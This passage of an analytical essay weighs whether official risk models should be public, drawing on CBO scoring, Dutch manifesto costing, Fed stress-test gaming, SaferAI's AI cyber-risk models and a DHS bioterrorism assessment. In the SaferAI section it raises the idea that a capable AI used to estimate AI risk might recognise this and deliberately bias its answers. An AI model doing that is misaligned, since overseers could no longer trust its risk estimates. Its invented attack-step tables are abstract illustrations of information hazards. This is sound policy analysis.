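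An in-between case arises if nobody helps people with the paper form and take-up really drops to 40 percent. The $400 million score is then accurate, but the sponsor has saved the money by keeping out people the bill was meant to help. A published model might encourage bills like that, which would be bad policy even though their scores were accurate.

### Drafting to the score

Sarin notes that drafters in Congress already reword bills to reach a target score. They do this without seeing the models, by sending each new version to the scorekeepers and waiting for a new score.

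Secrecy doesn't prevent gaming, but slowing it down gives some protection, because each request goes to an analyst who can see what has changed and ask why. A staff member with the code could test a thousand versions of a bill overnight and send CBO only the one that scored best. Supporters of open models conclude that the delay from secrecy only uses up analysts' time. Closed models also favour the offices whose requests CBO answers first. If everyone had the code, a bill's opponents could use it to look for signs of gaming.

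The clearest budget examples involve rules that were always public, such as the ten-year window. The Affordable Care Act created CLASS, a voluntary long-term care insurance programme in which people had to pay premiums for at least five years before they could claim. The programme would therefore collect premiums early in the window and pay most of the benefits after it. CBO estimated that CLASS would reduce deficits by about $70 billion over ten years, and warned that it would increase them later. The Obama administration abandoned the programme in 2011 before it had started, and Congress later repealed it.

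The waiting period also had an ordinary insurance purpose, which was to discourage people from joining only once they needed care, so it is hard to know how much of the design was meant to improve the score. But CBO's warning was public, so members who voted for the programme could have known that the saving would not last.

Unlike a fixed formula, CBO can respond to tricks. Its analysts read every bill, and publishing the model would not stop them from changing an assumption that no longer fits. They would find it harder to correct for a budget rule, such as the ten-year window, because Congress sets the rules.

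### Dutch parties and their manifestos

Dutch political parties have had practice with an official model since 1986, when CPB, the country's budget scorekeeper, began costing the election manifestos of parties that volunteer. A party submits a detailed list of measures, sees provisional results in confidence, and can revise the list before CPB publishes the final results. CPB also publishes descriptions of its models, so a party's economists can predict much of the result before they submit anything.

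Dutch critics complain that parties write their manifestos for the model. The number of jobs in the long run is one of the results that attracts most attention. Cutting unemployment benefits or giving tax credits to people in work raises that number. Extra spending on schools shows up mainly as a cost, because the estimates leave out most of what better-educated workers might later produce. A party that wants good figures therefore has a reason to prefer benefit cuts or tax credits to school spending.

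This isn't gaming in the strict sense if the benefit cuts really create the jobs, because the party has chosen a real effect that CPB measures over another that it doesn't. CPB also checks whether proposals are workable, which limits cruder tricks such as promising huge savings from unspecified efficiencies. The evidence that parties adapt to the models comes mostly from people who have watched or taken part in the process. Nobody can observe the manifesto a party would have written if it hadn't expected CPB to cost it.

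### How the Federal Reserve scores banks

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is a closer comparison for an AI risk scorer. It estimates how much large banks would lose in a disaster and uses those estimates to restrict what the banks can do with their money. It recently reversed its policy of keeping its models private.

These estimates are called stress tests. US authorities ran the first in 2009, when investors didn't know which banks were solvent. According to *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr 2025), the authorities tested 19 institutions and told ten to raise a total of $75 billion, and nine of the ten raised their share privately. Michael Barr worked at the Treasury in 2009 and is now a Federal Reserve governor. In 2010, Congress passed a law requiring regular tests.

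The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains how the test works. Staff write a scenario for a severe recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and other variables. They put the scenario and detailed data from each bank into 21 component models, which project the bank's revenues, expenses and losses over nine quarters. They then calculate how far the bank's capital ratio would fall. This ratio is the shareholders' money available to absorb losses, divided by the bank's assets weighted for risk.

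Since 2020 the result has helped to set how much capital each bank must hold above the basic minimum:

stress capital buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + one year of planned dividends

The dividends are also measured as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and the buffer cannot be lower than 2.5 percent. Suppose a bank has $400 billion of risk-weighted assets, its capital ratio falls from 12 to 9 percent in the test, and its planned dividends equal 0.5 percent. Its buffer is the 3-point fall plus the dividends, which comes to 3.5 percent, or $14 billion. If the bank can lower its projected loss, it can pay more to its shareholders or do more business with the same capital.

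Now suppose the Fed's model is wrong about one kind of loan.

| | Loss the model projects | Real loss in such a recession |
|---|---|---|
| Loan type A | 6 percent | 6 percent |
| Loan type B | 4 percent | 8 percent |

If the bank moves $50 billion from A to B, and the loans have the same risk weight, its projected losses fall by $1 billion and, ignoring tax, its buffer falls to $13 billion. But its real losses in the recession would be $1 billion higher. A bank that knows the model's coefficients can work this out before making any of the loans, provided it can estimate the real loss better than the Fed does.

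### What banks did while the models were secret

Before 2025 the Fed published the general structure of its models, the most important variables, and projected loss rates for some sample portfolios, but it withheld most of the equations and coefficients. Barr defended this policy in the 2025 speech, comparing full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". He argued that the conditions of a real crisis aren't fully known beforehand.

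Banks found ways to game the tests anyway. In the late 2010s some of them bought what Barr calls "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenarios. The contracts were short-term, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. They reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But in a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep renewing them at prohibitive prices. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice. The banks could do this without the equations because they knew roughly what sort of recession the Fed would choose.

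The Federal Reserve cites research on subtler responses. In *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2020), Marcia Cornett and colleagues compared tested banks with untested ones. The tested banks' capital ratios rose more in the quarter on which the test was based, and the difference then reversed. This looks like window dressing, meaning temporary changes that make a balance sheet look safer when it is assessed. Falk Bräuning and José Fillat found in 2019 that tested banks' portfolios had become more alike, and that banks with poor results moved toward the portfolios of banks with good ones. If many banks hold the same assets because the Fed treats those assets leniently, one mistake in its models can hurt all of those banks at once.

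Banks responded to what they could see, which was the test date and each other's results. That is a good reason to expect them to respond to the coefficients in the full equations too, but neither study measured whether they would or how strongly.

Secrecy can also lead a bank to avoid a sound investment because it can't tell how the regulator will treat it, as Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams showed with a theoretical model in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). The regulator can reduce this fear by making the secret test easier, but revealing some of its model may still be better. Their argument is about which details to disclose, and it doesn't support publishing everything or nothing.

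### The lawsuit and the reversal

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would propose disclosing its models and inviting comments on them. Bank trade associations sued it that month. According to Hintze (2026), they complained that opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjustified results. Disclosing the models already had support inside the Fed, including from Randal Quarles, its vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021. The two sides asked the court to pause the case while the Fed prepared its proposals, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2025).

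On October 24, 2025, the Fed released the proposals and posted the equations, variables and coefficients for its models, along with the reasons for its choices and the alternatives it had considered. It proposed to publish this documentation every year and to answer public comments on any important change before using it. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Michelle Bowman, the current vice chair for supervision, welcomed the proposals but regretted that it had taken a lawsuit to get the board to act.

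The Fed expected public comments to improve the models, and banks to plan better once they could predict their requirements. But it conceded in its economic analysis that banks could "more easily optimize their exposures to minimize capital requirements" and that risks might build up where its models were weak. To counter this, it proposed moving the date of the balance sheets it tests from December 31 to September 30, so that banks could no longer adjust them after seeing that year's scenario. For banks with large trading businesses, it also proposed choosing the date for testing their trading positions from a full year instead of five months, which would make window dressing harder.

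Both defences work against last-minute changes. They do little about the $50 billion move into type B loans, because a bank can make that move permanently and the same equations will probably apply next year.

Barr cast the only vote against. Barr's *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) gives ten objections, the first being that having to invite comments on every important change would make the models slow to adapt. Something similar happened before the 2008 crisis, when supervisors' stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac became formulaic and missed the growing danger. Barr also expected banks to object only to the parts of the models that raised their requirements, so their comments would push capital requirements down year after year. This would be lobbying rather than gaming, but it could weaken the tests just as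 much.

Barr also objected that the Fed had published its equations before anyone could comment on whether it should. If the comments showed that disclosure was a mistake, he wrote, the Fed could not take the details back until the models themselves changed. He further complained that the Fed admitted gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much. This is a serious gap in the analysis, since the Fed still concluded that the benefits justified the drawbacks.

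Barr would have preferred to separate the tests from the capital requirements. The Fed would set the buffers by a general rule, at a higher level for banks with large trading businesses, and keep the stress tests as a tool for supervisors. It could then keep changing its models freely and would have no legal reason to publish them. But the buffers would match each bank's risks less closely. Banking Dive reported that the Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, called the approach "poor policy" and inconsistent with the law. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who like Barr opposed the Fed's plans, said certainty was the opposite of what a stress test should provide.

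### The outcome in 2026

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept every bank's existing buffer until 2027, when it could calculate new ones using models that took account of public comments. Barr (2026) dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, arguing that the tests were already stagnating as predicted. The freeze supports that prediction, but it came in the first year of a new system and may not recur.

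The year's test did not affect any bank's capital requirements. The 32 banks lost nearly $708 billion in the hypothetical recession, and their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8 to 11.2 percent, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that this was the smallest fall since the 2020 reform.

This result doesn't show whether banks gamed the test. The Fed tested their balance sheets as of the end of December 2025, about two months after it had published the models and a draft of the scenario, so they had some time to adjust. But two months is a short time to change a large bank's lending, and Barr had already described the draft as mild by past standards.

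The board finalized the changes on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell 2026). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (Bao), an article on a Chinese financial news site, says the rules closely follow the 2025 proposals. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. Each year it will also test banks with large trading businesses against two hypothetical market crashes and count the larger loss. From 2028 it will average each bank's results over two years. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

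Barr was again the lone dissenter. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, said the Fed should stop using an "increasingly hollow" exercise to set capital requirements. The bank groups welcomed the rules. The gaming Barr predicts would take years to show up. The most convincing evidence would be a recession in which banks lost much more than the Fed had projected on assets to which its models had assigned low loss rates.

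### When gaming is likely

Gaming is easiest when the official measure is narrow. A bank's buffer depends on one ratio, so the bank can improve the ratio while becoming riskier in ways the models miss. Scoring the bank on the worse of two market crashes broadens the measure a little, because a hedge against one crash may not help in the other.

Gaming a model also has to be worth a lot of money. Banks will pay for expert staff and complicated contracts to save billions of dollars in capital, but no sponsor would do that for an $18 million railway safety bill. Barr's plan would reduce the temptation by separating the capital requirement from the test, but it would also remove much of the reason for outsiders to care about the result.

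The risk of gaming also depends on who can use the published details. The Fed tests a few dozen banks, all with modelling teams and confidential records of their own loans. Each bank can run its data through the published equations, but an academic trying to catch a bank gaming them can't get those data. Congressional offices are smaller, and the text of a bill is public by the time members vote, so outsiders have a better chance of spotting any gaming. The makers of the most capable AI systems, who can tune a system to a test they know, are much more like the banks than the congressional offices.

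A published rule is safer if the scorer can change it quickly. CBO can drop a bad take-up assumption in its next estimate. The Fed has promised not to make important changes until it has proposed them and answered comments, so a bank that has found a weakness in the models can profit from it in the meantime.

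## What would an AI risk scorer's model contain?

A model of AI risk starts with a written scenario in which something goes badly wrong, as a bank stress test does. Analysts break the scenario into steps and estimate how likely each step is with and without the AI system. They combine the estimates into an expected harm for each case. The difference between the two is the expected harm that the system adds, much as a bill's score is the change it makes to the budget.

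Suppose a scorer wants to know how far an AI system would help criminals who break into companies and encrypt their files for ransom. In this invented example, 50 groups each make two attempts a year, 1 percent of attempts succeed without AI, and every success does $100 million of harm. The expected harm per year is

50 × 2 × 0.01 × $100 million = $100 million

With the system's help, 3 percent of attempts succeed. If nothing else changes, the expected harm rises to $300 million.

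These are averages over many imagined years, and in a real year all 100 attempts might fail. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent without AI (1 − 0.99^100) and 95 percent with it. The scorer could truthfully report that the system triples the expected harm, or that it makes a year with a successful attack about 1.5 times as likely, so it would have to state which quantity it was reporting.

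Analysts would build up the 1 and 3 percent from the stages of an attack:

| Step | Chance of success without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the company's network | 20 percent | 30 percent |
| Spread to the machines that hold the important files | 25 percent | 40 percent |
| Encrypt the files and halt the business | 20 percent | 25 percent |
| All three | 1 percent | 3 percent |

Each figure applies only to groups that have completed the step before, so the analysts can multiply the figures. The system helps most with spreading, so a company that can strengthen only one defence has a reason to choose the one against spreading.

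AI can also add harm by leading more groups to attempt attacks, even if no single attack becomes more likely to work. If the system also attracts 25 new groups, the expected harm is $450 million.

### Where the estimates come from

Analysts can fill in the column without AI using police reports, case studies and figures from security companies. The column with AI is harder. Developers and outside testers run capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, such as solve a set of hacking puzzles. A high score shows that the system can solve the puzzles, but not how much more often a criminal who uses it would succeed.

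That increase in a person's chance of success, 2 percentage points in the example, is called uplift. Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving the AI system to some volunteers but not to others and comparing their results. But successes are rare. With 200 people in each group, the researchers would expect two successes without AI and six with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. They also can't recruit a foreign intelligence service, or test an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

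Modellers therefore turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for numbers and combining the answers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review that followed a workshop with 22 specialists, describes elicitation as partly a way to make up for evaluations that don't measure what a risk model needs.

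Errors in the answers multiply. If the number of groups, the attempts per group, the success rate and the harm could each be half or double the best guess, the $300 million could be anything from $19 million to $4.8 billion. The extremes are unlikely because all four guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. To find a more realistic range, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplies them.

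### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has led one of the first attempts to apply this approach to AI in detail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. They range in sophistication from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a state agency stealing missile designs from a defence contractor. The other seven include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of small and large electricity utilities.

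The team chose the nine scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, then dropping combinations that were unrealistic or too similar to others. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the results can't show how often AI matters across cybercrime as a whole.

Each model has the same four factors as the invented example. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities for up to 14 steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. One cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. SaferAI calls the level of risk without AI the "baseline", which is unrelated to current law. Its figures come mostly from the years before criminals widely used AI. Jackson and colleagues expect this baseline to become harder to estimate as attackers use AI in ways nobody can see.

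To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two public sets of tests. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine an AI system that could solve a given task and every easier one. The experts then estimated each factor in the model for attackers who had that system.

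The ransomware model for small companies had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates and give a range and reasons for each. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine made their estimates, discussed their differences and estimated again. They did this for only one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had Anthropic's AI system Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five security experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

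### What the models showed

In seven of the nine modeled scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. It rose further when the researchers assumed a system that could solve all the test tasks. The largest relative increase from the 2025 systems was in the amateur invoice fraud scenario. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios. The ransomware models gave no clear sign that AI would let gangs move from attacking small companies to attacking large ones.

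In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected harm fell with the 2025 systems. Claude reasoned that the AI tools of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But some of the fall came from how Claude stated its uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the researchers' formula for the average is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

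Suppose the damage from an attack is most likely to be $100 million but could be anywhere from $40 million to $460 million, and the average, or expected harm, is $150 million. If Claude narrows the range to between $60 million and $140 million without changing the most likely figure, expected harm falls by a third, to $100 million. Murray and colleagues noticed that Claude had narrowed ranges in this way. Someone who saw only the totals might have concluded that AI makes espionage less harmful.

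The researchers compared Claude's estimates with the human experts' on the small-company ransomware model. Claude's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. In the invented example, lowering the number of groups, the attempts and the damage by 70 percent each would reduce the $300 million to about $8 million. In the real model, the human estimates sometimes implied an increase in harm more than ten times as large as Claude's did. The researchers accept that the totals based on Claude's answers may be too low.

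Jackson and colleagues also warn that using AI systems to estimate the risks of AI systems could be circular. A sufficiently capable system might recognise that it is being used to assess AI risk and deliberately bias its answers.

### What SaferAI released, and its weak points

The report describes the method, summarises all nine scenarios and explains many of the estimates. It includes one complete baseline model, for ransomware against small companies. The team promised to release the code, the prompts and an interactive results explorer separately. An outsider with only the report can follow the reasoning and challenge particular numbers, but can't rerun all nine models.

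Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. Their models leave out improvements in companies' defences and assume that attackers can get round an AI system's safeguards. The models treat every step as a complete success or failure and can't cover a completely new kind of attack. The experts may also have underestimated rare disasters. The nine scenarios don't add up to the total risk from cybercrime, so a developer could not use them to state how much harm releasing a system would do.

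In an online discussion of SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a member of the team said the main limitation was probably the reliance on just two sets of tests, and that the team was adding other kinds of evidence. This limitation matters for the invoice fraud result, which showed the largest increase from current AI, because much of that crime consists of deceiving people, which neither set of tests measures.

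A scorer concerned with catastrophes would have even less evidence to work with. California's 2025 law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Suppose an attack on that scale has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and an AI system raises this to 3 percent. The chance of ten years without an attack would be 90 percent at the lower rate and 74 percent at the higher one, so ten years without an attack would be weak evidence about which estimate was right.

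### Who makes such estimates now

AI developers test their systems before release, but their safety policies mostly set limits on what a system can do, not on the probability or size of harm, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, advises companies to write detailed threat scenarios that include an estimated impact. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by calling for risk modelling and risk estimation using "state of the art" methods. The code doesn't define those methods, and Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on what they are.

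Employees of AI developers sometimes give personal estimates. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Such an estimate can start a debate, but unless the person giving it breaks it into steps, critics can't tell which part they disagree with.

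Other estimates come from outside research groups. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked experts about one AI capability that would help people create self-spreading malicious software. Their median estimate of the chance of an attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high if the capability were widely available. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about what developers should do.

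The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which several AI systems make weekly forecasts of the probability of catastrophes. Each system does its own research and briefly explains its forecast. For comparison, the institute's announcement, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), cites expert estimates of a 0.3 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. These forecasts cover the whole world, so they don't show how much risk a particular AI system adds.

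Governments contribute mainly by testing. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, runs AI systems on "cyber ranges", practice networks built to resemble real ones. The British government also publishes a National Risk Register. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how the register places threats from pandemics to cyberattacks in bands of likelihood and impact. Bands are easier to defend than exact numbers, but an AI system could triple the chance of an attack without moving the attack into a higher band.

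### Proposals for an official scorer

Nobody appears to have proposed an official AI risk scorer modelled on CBO, though people have suggested copying CBO for other subjects. Brookings' *How carbon scoring can help Congress make real progress on climate change* argues that Congress should routinely estimate each bill's effect on carbon emissions. Emissions have a natural unit and official targets to compare them with, whereas AI risk modellers still disagree about how to build their models.

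The closest proposal for AI is in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026), which calls for the government to run an exercise for AI catastrophes like the one it runs with insurers for terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set up a programme in which the government shares the cost of extreme terrorist attacks with insurance companies. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires most participating insurers to estimate their losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malicious software disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury receives the insurers' estimates in aggregated, anonymous form, and the programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

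Such an exercise would supply only part of a risk model. The insurers estimate losses from an attack they are told to assume has happened. In the ransomware example, they could supply the $100 million of harm per success, but not the 1 percent or the 3 percent. They also wouldn't compare one AI system with another. Carpenter and colleagues think writing the scenarios would be valuable even if the loss estimates were rough, because it prompts people to think about countermeasures.

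Other proposals would create testers or raters. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the most powerful systems to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, proposes independent organisations that would check systems against a level of acceptable risk that government bodies set. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests an index that would rate developers' safety practices much as credit agencies rate borrowers. Such a rating could show that one developer is more careful than another without estimating how much harm either might cause.

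Some participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop preferred a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together the results of many independent models. An AI version could show where the models agree, but other groups would have to build those models first. The participants also worried that governments and developers would press such a body to keep its estimates low.

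### Which parts could be public?

A scorer would have to decide separately about each part of its model. Workshop participants favoured sharing the general findings widely and keeping the detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. Applied to the ransomware example, a provisional division might look like this:

| Part of the model | In the example | Provisional class |
|---|---|---|
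| Method | The formula, and the way of combining experts' ranges | Open |
| Code | The program that does the arithmetic | Open, without any sensitive figures |
| General scenario | Criminals encrypt a company's files for ransom | Open |
| Public data on attacks without AI | 50 groups, two attempts each | Open |
| Final estimate | $300 million a year, with a range | Open for a released AI system |
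| Detailed attack path | The weaknesses that the groups exploit, and in what order | Possibly hazardous |
| Estimates for each step | AI raises the chance of spreading from 25 to 40 percent | Possibly hazardous |
| Evaluation tasks | The hacking problems, with their solutions | Possibly hazardous |
| Experts' reasons | Why they chose 40 percent | Possibly hazardous if they describe a technique |
| Private data on attacks | A security company's records of failed break-ins | Possibly confidential |
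| Results for an unreleased AI system | Its scores on the hacking problems | Possibly confidential |
| Usage records | Customers' requests for help with ransomware | Possibly confidential |
| Strength of safeguards | How often users get round the system's refusals, and how | Possibly hazardous and confidential |

The estimates for each step are the hardest part of the model to classify as open or closed. Like the 60 percent take-up rate behind the $500 payment, they are the judgements critics would most want to examine. SaferAI's researchers published specific numbers so that other experts could pinpoint where they disagreed. But participants in the workshop thought a model's structure would often be more useful to share than its raw numbers, which may be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

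## Which parts of an AI risk model would be dangerous to publish?

The step estimates that critics would most want to examine could also help an attacker. This kind of problem is usually called an information hazard, a term from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper lists many kinds, but only a few matter much for a risk model.

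A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable reader may be able to work out the details. For example, just knowing that a nuclear bomb is possible would help someone who wanted to build one. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that may already be public. An attacker faces "a vast search task" because there are countless ways to do harm, and anyone who singles out the most promising ones shortens the search.

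A scorer can usually keep dangerous data out of its model, because it needs the probability that a step succeeds, not instructions for carrying it out. Attention hazards are harder to remove, because a risk model is meant to identify the greatest dangers. Bostrom observes that the better defenders are at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

### What an attacker could learn

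Suppose an invented attack has three steps, and an attacker has to complete all of them.

| Step | Chance of success | Chance for the whole attack if this step became certain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 percent | 2.5 percent |
| B | 50 percent | 4 percent |
| C | 5 percent | 40 percent |

The whole attack currently works 2 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05). An attacker who knew only that total might spend a year perfecting step A and gain almost nothing. The last column shows that step C is the main obstacle. That column is a simple sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a result changes when one input changes. Careful modellers routinely publish such analyses, and this one contains no technique, tool or material.

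Governments need the same table. The difficulty of Step C currently prevents most attacks, so they would want to know quickly if a new AI system made that step easier.

Removing only the dangerous number, the 5 percent, doesn't work here, because a reader can calculate it from the published total and the other two steps, as with the drug rebates. The scorer would have to withhold a second number or give the total only as a wide range.

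Other parts of a model could also save an attacker time. The list of scenarios shows which attacks specialists take seriously, and sometimes which ones they dropped as unrealistic. Estimates of how often the police would intervene at each stage show where an attacker has to be careful. Comparing the estimates with and without AI shows which step the AI system helps with most. If the scorer publishes this comparison for several systems, a criminal can see which one to use.

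How much any of this helps depends on the reader. A foreign intelligence agency probably already knows where the obstacle is, and an amateur may be unable to do anything about it. The greatest danger comes from people in between, who have the skill to act on good advice but no specialists to give it.

### A secret model of bioterrorism

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has built a risk model with this problem. In 2004 a presidential directive called for regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons, to guide spending on defences. The research contractor Battelle completed the first one, the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, in nine months. DHS sent it to the White House in January 2006 as a classified document, according to *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019).

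DHS then asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to have a committee of independent scientists review the method. Their report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes, needless complexity, and far more detail than the data could support. The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS corrected its faults.

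The model covered 28 biological agents and divided an attack into 17 stages, from the attackers' first decisions to the detection of the attack. At each stage, experts estimated the probability of every possible outcome. The analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path, then multiplied the result by the expected deaths, as in the ransomware example. One agent had 192,928 paths. The main product was a ranking of the agents.

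The committee published these details in the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the review. It named all 17 stages and gave the number of outcomes at each one, but left out the complete list of outcomes. Its sample chart of the ranking used invented data. DHS checked the report for security before publication, and the committee then reworded a few statements that readers might misinterpret (National Research Council, 2008). So the government was willing to show the public the structure of a bioterrorism model, but not its results.

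### What the reviewers found

DHS's report on the assessment did not define every variable or include a complete mathematical model showing how the inputs produce each output. DHS wrote that model only after the committee asked for it.

The report also left out the total risk, which readers needed. DHS divided each agent's risk by the total for all 28 agents, so the results added up to 1. Suppose three agents were expected to cause 600, 300 and 100 deaths. The report would show 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a new detector then cut the deaths from every agent by two-thirds, the report would show the same figures, and readers could not tell that the risk had fallen. The committee used a similar example to argue that the results were "essentially useless" for managing risk.

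Nobody could reproduce or check the results without the missing total. DHS classified the rescaled results and would have classified the originals too, so secrecy doesn't explain the omission. The committee guessed that someone had wanted to make the numbers look less stark. The ranking that remained would save an attacker time, but a government needs the missing total to decide whether a $1 billion detector is worth buying.

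One error was in the formula for the expected number of successful attacks by an attacker who keeps striking until stopped. If each further attack succeeds with probability p, the correct number, including the first attack, is 1/(1 − p). The original model used 1 + p/(1 + p)², which is too low. When the committee objected, Battelle offered 1 + p/(1 − p)², which is too high.

| p | Correct number | Original formula | Replacement |
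|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.25 | 91 |

The model multiplied expected deaths by this number, so a large p would make the answer badly wrong. The committee chose 0.9 only as an illustration. A reader can find the original mistake by setting p to 1. If every attack succeeds, the attacks should never end, but the formula predicts only 1.25 of them. This check requires no secret data, and the formula would be no use to a terrorist. The committee pointed out the error only in October 2006, about eight months after the assessment had reached the White House.

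In its rebuttal, DHS (2008) admitted one mistake, which it said had no effect on the results, and blamed the other alleged errors on the committee's misunderstandings. It also said that a simpler parallel analysis had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement without the classified results.

### Modelling attackers who think

The committee's deepest objection was that the model treated terrorists' choices like equipment failures. DHS had taken the method from studies of nuclear reactor accidents, in which a valve fails with some probability. Five committee members explained the objection in a separate article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). If experts had used the method before September 11, 2001, they would have assigned low probabilities to terrorists choosing the World Trade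 Center and to their choosing planes. Multiplying these by the expected deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. But the terrorists deliberately picked a target and a weapon that suited their aims.

DHS replied that the experts had considered terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities. It also doubted that terrorists could work out which plan would do the most damage, since even the government, with its sophisticated models, sometimes could not. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes a perfectly informed attacker, but it doesn't fully answer the committee's other point that attackers can watch a country's defences and change their plans, while the probabilities in the model stay fixed.

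Parnell and colleagues recommended models that calculate which actions would best achieve the terrorists' objectives, instead of asking experts to guess. A government could use such a model to find its worst weakness, but its output would also show attackers their best plan. An AI risk scorer that took this advice would have a better model but a stronger reason to keep the results secret.

### What secrecy cost

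Secrecy made the review harder. The committee's first report, in early 2007, was much milder than its final one. The committee said this was because it had received the full assessment only after issuing the first report. DHS disputed this and produced records showing that in October 2006 it had sent copies to the Academies' headquarters and to two of the committee's 13 members, including the chairman. If the document had been public, all 13 could have read it before giving any opinion.

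The assessment also failed many of the people it was meant to help. Parnell and colleagues complained that those who had to prepare for an attack, many of whom work for local governments or private organisations, could not see the model's assumptions or easily test their own plans with it. Most of the experts who supplied the probabilities came from Battelle, the contractor that built the model, although DHS planned to consult more widely next time.

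But secrecy didn't cause every fault. Open models can be too complicated as well, and the contractor had only nine months. A later review found that some DHS contractors treated their risk models as company property, which was another obstacle. Officials with full clearance can also be unable to judge the work. The National Academies said it was not always clear that DHS's leaders understood the scientific concerns about the bioterrorism model.

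DHS kept the assessment and revised it. It responded to the review by publicly promising to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, and said in its rebuttal that the 2008 edition already included several. Parnell and colleagues answered that none of that edition's changes would alter the committee's judgement. DHS had planned to add more agents and model the consequences in more detail, whereas the committee wanted less detail.

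*National Preparedness*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that more officials did get to see the models. Working groups let the health and defence departments examine them and comment on the assessments, though DHS had no written procedures for this. DHS produced further editions of the assessment in 2010 and 2016. By 2017 it was using the gaps in the assessment to choose laboratory research, which had updated the data on eight agents since 2010, according to GAO's *Federal Efforts to Develop Biological Threat Awareness* (2017). The assessment had become a guide to what the government didn't know, and a rough model may be good enough for that.

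### The bird flu papers

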